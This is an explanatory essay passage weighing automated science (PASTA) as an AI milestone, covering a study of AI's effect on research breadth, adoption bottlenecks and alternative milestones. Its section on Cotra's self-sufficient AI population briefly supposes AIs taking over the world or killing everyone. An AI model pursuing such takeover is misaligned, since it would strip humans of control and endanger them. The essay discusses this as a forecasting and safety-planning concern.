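| Citations per researcher each year | 4.84 times as many |
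| Time before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
| Range of topics | 4.63% narrower |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% less |

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics than other papers in all six disciplines and in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. The main reason seems to be that scientists use AI where data is plentiful. AI use had almost no connection with a topic's funding priority or its earlier impact. Hao and colleagues describe the researchers around popular topics as "lonely crowds", who work on similar problems but take little notice of each other.

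The career figures may overstate how much AI helps scientists, because productive scientists may be more likely to use it. AI users still had an advantage when Hao and colleagues compared researchers with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

The 4.63% figure means that AI papers cover less ground than other papers, not that science as a whole covers less ground than it did before. The range of science would shrink only if scientists had abandoned other topics to write the AI papers, rather than writing them in addition to all the others. That is plausible, but this comparison can't show it. Papers that built on AI papers covered 3.46% more ground than those that built on other work.

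AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect by drawing research towards proteins that scientists had neglected. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation, because AlphaFold created information where there had been very little. AI may narrow science if it only analyses existing data, but could broaden it by producing new data.

Most of the AI in the study was also conventional machine learning, and the study left out mathematics and computer science, where AI agents have made the most progress. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, whereas AI company leaders are predicting what very different systems will do. This is the best reply, because an AI that could do all of a scientist's work could also read every new paper, check the code and look for neglected ideas, so human attention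 would matter much less.

However, this assumes that checking speeds up along with writing. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that an abundance of hypotheses could hinder progress unless they can be tested reliably on the same scale. Checking has not kept up everywhere. *AI in scientific publishing* (*Science*, 2026) reports that publishers need more human effort to check AI-generated papers, which makes publishing slower and more expensive.

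The definition of PASTA already accounts for this problem, because AI must speed up science to qualify, not just write more papers. The objection is another reason not to track progress by counting papers, but it is a weak reason to think automated science would be unimportant.

### When ideas are not the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that even real discoveries may not change much quickly. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a clear milestone for its developers because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects on the world were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither property. Automated science might not have them either, since the last human step in research could be automated without anyone noticing, and the results might take decades to spread.

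Narayanan and Kapoor call the spread of a new technology diffusion. Companies have to turn the technology into useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to write rules for it. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. They therefore expect the weakest sector to limit long-run growth, and they write that producing new findings is not the bottleneck in science.

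Medical research is their clearest example. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher without supervision depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society shouldn't and won't, so the AI couldn't do the job no matter how capable it was.

The same problem affects Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes both abilities, such as proving theorems, and activities, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the activities depend on how much power people give the system. The same AI could therefore meet the definition in a laboratory that lets it order chemicals but not in one that doesn't.

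Suppose AI raises the number of promising kidney drugs from four a year to 40, but hospitals can recruit enough patients for only four trials a year. Doctors would still test only four drugs. Those four might be better if AI could pick them from the 40, but predicting which drugs will work in people is one of the hardest parts of developing them. AlphaFold has had no measurable effect on early drug development, which also supports the objection.

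The objection is weaker for AI research. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. AI companies face little regulation, are keen on new technology, and already automate as much of their research as they can. If suppliers are slow to automate, AI companies can try to take over the suppliers' work. Cotra calls this an open research problem, and her argument looks weaker for chip factories than for software.

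Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks in AI research too, but they concede that they could be wrong and that AI improving itself might cause some sudden changes even if the rest of the economy adapted slowly. They want early warning systems for this and note that definitions of AGI don't provide them. This is close to an argument for using the automated AI researcher as a milestone. Their objection therefore applies much more to forecasts of cured diseases and rapid economic growth than to forecasts of faster AI progress.

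### Too late to prepare

A government that planned only for automated science could miss dangers that arrive sooner. AI could replace many office workers without being able to design an experiment, and it could help criminals break into computer networks without making a publishable scientific discovery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is humanlike in every respect.

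People would also disagree about whether the milestone had passed. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicts a long dispute in its title. Careful rules lengthen the delay. Under the sample criterion for a major discovery given earlier, judges must wait two years before they can vote. If AI research were twice as fast by then, the field would make four years' progress at the old rate during that wait.

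The best reply is that planners can act before the milestone is confirmed. A town builds flood defences based on engineers' estimates of the chance of a flood. Similarly, Karnofsky's estimate of a more than 10% chance by 2036 was a reason to start preparing in 2021. Planners can also watch for earlier steps, such as an automated coder.

Planners can use automated science to decide when to act only if they can forecast it reasonably well, and forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive have moved by more than a year within a few months. Planners would do better to prepare for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, as AI becomes capable of them. Automated science would then be one of several developments to forecast, and planners would not time their actions by it.

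### An alternative milestone

Cotra's post proposes a different milestone, which she hopes will cause fewer arguments than AGI. The milestone is a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AIs that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips, and eventually to mine quartz, manufacture new chips and build power stations.

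| | PASTA | Self-sufficient AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI must be able to do | Essentially everything people do to advance science and technology | Everything needed to keep AIs running and make more of them |
| Medical research | Included | Not needed |
| Mines, factories and power stations | AI must be able to improve the technology | AI and robots must be able to take over from the people who run them |
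| Main reason to forecast it | Explosive scientific progress | The risk that AI could survive without people |

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects many people who say we already have AGI to find this forecast crazy. She considers that an advantage, because a forecast should show how much people disagree.

Her milestone is much more vivid than PASTA, and its connection to the worst outcome is clear. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be destroying themselves too. It also depends on what people have actually built, so an AI that could run a power station wouldn't count if there were no robots for it to use. (AIs might find a way to build the robots in time, which makes the boundary less clear.)

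But nobody can run the test for Cotra's milestone, AI self-sufficiency. She expects a period when people still do a few jobs and it is unclear whether AI could manage without them. This is also a problem for PASTA. Her milestone doesn't give more time to prepare, either. She thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world while they still depended on people for physical work, and says nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before introducing safety measures. Self-sufficiency would probably also come after automated AI research, which doesn't require AI to run mines.

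Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, advises people who predict a dramatic change to say as specifically as they can what will trigger it and why, rather than replace AGI with one other term (Toner 2026). One of her examples is fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. For planners worried about AI that improves itself, such automation seems a better milestone than PASTA or self-sufficiency. It would probably arrive first, and an outside investigator with access to a company's records could look for signs that it was approaching.

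### What a better definition could fix

The collective-discovery objection is almost entirely about wording, because a definition that lists the work AI must do doesn't have to identify a discoverer. Requiring solved problems or working treatments also answers most of the objection about papers. The remaining claim, that science can't progress without human understanding, is an objection to the milestone itself, though mainly in fields like pure mathematics.

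The objection about testing and adoption is the most serious challenge to the idea that automated science would quickly transform the world, and rewording the milestone would not answer it. A definition could require new drugs to reach patients, but meeting it would then depend on hospitals and regulators as much as on AI. The objection about warning time applies to relying on any single milestone to decide when to prepare, even one that is perfectly worded and matters as much as Karnofsky thinks.
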